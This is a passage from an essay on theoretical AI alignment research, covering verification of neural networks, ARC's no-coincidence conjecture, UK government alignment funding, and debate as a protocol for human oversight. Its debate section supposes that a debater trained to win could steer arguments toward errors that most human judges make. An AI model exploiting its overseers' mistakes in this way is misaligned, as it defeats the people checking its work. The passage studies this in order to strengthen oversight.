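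The theorem rules out a single checker for all systems, but it does not rule out checking a particular system. A neural network with 60 binary inputs and a fixed number of steps always stops, and trying all 2⁶⁰ inputs would show whether any produces a harmful output. That question is in NP, with the harmful input as the certificate. It is also NP-hard, because a network can evaluate the clauses of a formula. Yet SAT solvers often handle very large formulas, and engineers can choose designs that are easier to check. Melo and colleagues similarly recommend building systems that are guaranteed to halt, though this guarantee alone would not make them safe or easy to check.

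Aran Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) gives bounds on how much people and AI systems must communicate to reach agreement. It extends Scott Aaronson's 2005 work on agreement between two people to many parties and many objectives, and the communication required rises with the number of each. These bounds describe the worst case in a model, so a particular person and system might need much less.

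### The no-coincidence conjecture

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, want to explain mechanically why a trained neural network behaves as it does. They assume that such explanations exist, and in 2023 they tried to turn this assumption into a precise conjecture. ARC's paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes the conjecture, which builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's informal principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason.

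The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Each circuit takes and returns 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved randomly, each of them would have roughly a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, and the chance that none did would be about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns the final zeros into ones.

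According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time verifier that accepts some short piece of advice for every circuit with this property, but accepts no advice for 99 per cent of random circuits. The advice works like a certificate, except that the verifier may also accept advice for some circuits without the property.

A reduction from satisfiability shows what would follow if the verifier could never be fooled. Given a circuit C with n inputs and a yes-or-no output, one can build a reversible circuit that takes three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. It returns them unchanged if C(x) is yes, and flips every bit of z if C(x) is no. An input that ends in n zeros then gives an output that ends in n zeros exactly when C(x) is yes, so the new circuit has the property exactly when C is unsatisfiable. (The ARC post mistakenly has "satisfiable" here.) A perfect verifier would therefore provide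 short proofs of unsatisfiability. Most theorists doubt that such proofs always exist, but the conjecture requires only a much weaker verifier.

Few people have taken up the conjecture. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, with an extra assumption, the conjecture implies stronger versions of itself. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* lists one other follow-up, on wide neural networks, and estimates that one to ten people work full-time on the whole approach. In 2025 ARC turned to a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as predicting a network's outputs better than random sampling does. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it.

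### Government money

The UK government's AI Security Institute has tried to bring more theorists into the field. Its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (July 2025) introduced a fund of over £15 million. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to *The Alignment Project*, the official call for applications. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists computational complexity theory second among the priorities, after information theory and cryptography.

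The journalist Tom Quinn reports that the fund grew to over £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, for a first group of sixty projects. Chen and colleagues acknowledge its support, so it has already funded at least one result by researchers new to debate. Complexity theory gets only part of the money, but the subject needs little equipment, so even a small part is substantial.

The fund may not become a regular programme like the National Science Foundation's. The AI Security Institute had expected to take new applications in summer 2026 (*Our priority research areas*). It later said that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants (*The Alignment Project*).

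### The six conditions and the human judge

The judgements in this table are again rough.

| Condition | Debate | Impossibility results | No-coincidence conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed target | Mostly: protocols for more problems under weaker assumptions | Yes | Yes, though ARC might revise the statement |
| Results compose | Partly, since new protocols reuse parts of old ones | Yes, through reductions | Little so far |
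| Quick to check | The 2018 theorem, but not all the later ones | Yes | The reduction, yes |
| Cases for students | Some | Few that would surprise anyone | Few |
| Outside users | Complexity theorists and cryptographers | Few | Few |
| Value while the main question is open | Depends on how well people fit the model | Yes, as a warning | Partly |

Debate's strength is that theorists can study it in terms they already know. It is weakest where the mathematics has to apply to people and real AI systems. A reduction connects two exactly defined problems, but debate also requires treating a human judge as an oracle, and no theorem justifies doing so.

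An oracle's answers are correct by definition, but people make mistakes. In 2023 Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate still works if the judge is wrong about some of the questions. Random mistakes are easier to handle, because one can ask several people. Mistakes that most people make are more dangerous, because training a debater to win rewards it for steering the argument towards them.

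Stability is also an assumption about the task. Li and colleagues argue that people should distrust a fragile argument whose parts all depend on imprecise judgements. This is reasonable for a review of medical studies, but the 2023 paper's main example is a legal contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. A contract is sound only if every clause is, so the argument that it is sound is about as fragile as an argument can be. Chen and colleagues also use a contract as an example, and they suggest making a task more robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people. This would reduce errors about each clause, but one bad clause would still make the contract unsound. They leave the question of which realistic tasks meet their condition to future work.

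The theorems also assume that the AI debaters play well, but training may not produce such debaters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions whether the PSPACE theorem shows that people could supervise systems that solve such problems, and argues that a theory of oversight should centre on learning. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even honest debaters could cause harm by passing on information they should not disclose, without breaking the rules.

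Rabin could defend polynomial time by citing the running times of existing algorithms, but debate has no comparable record yet. The experiments measure how often judges reach the right answer, whereas the theorems depend on how reliably people judge single steps and how many real arguments are stable. Researchers could, for example, measure reliability by asking many people to judge the same disputed step, and stability by counting how many errors it takes to overturn a typical argument.
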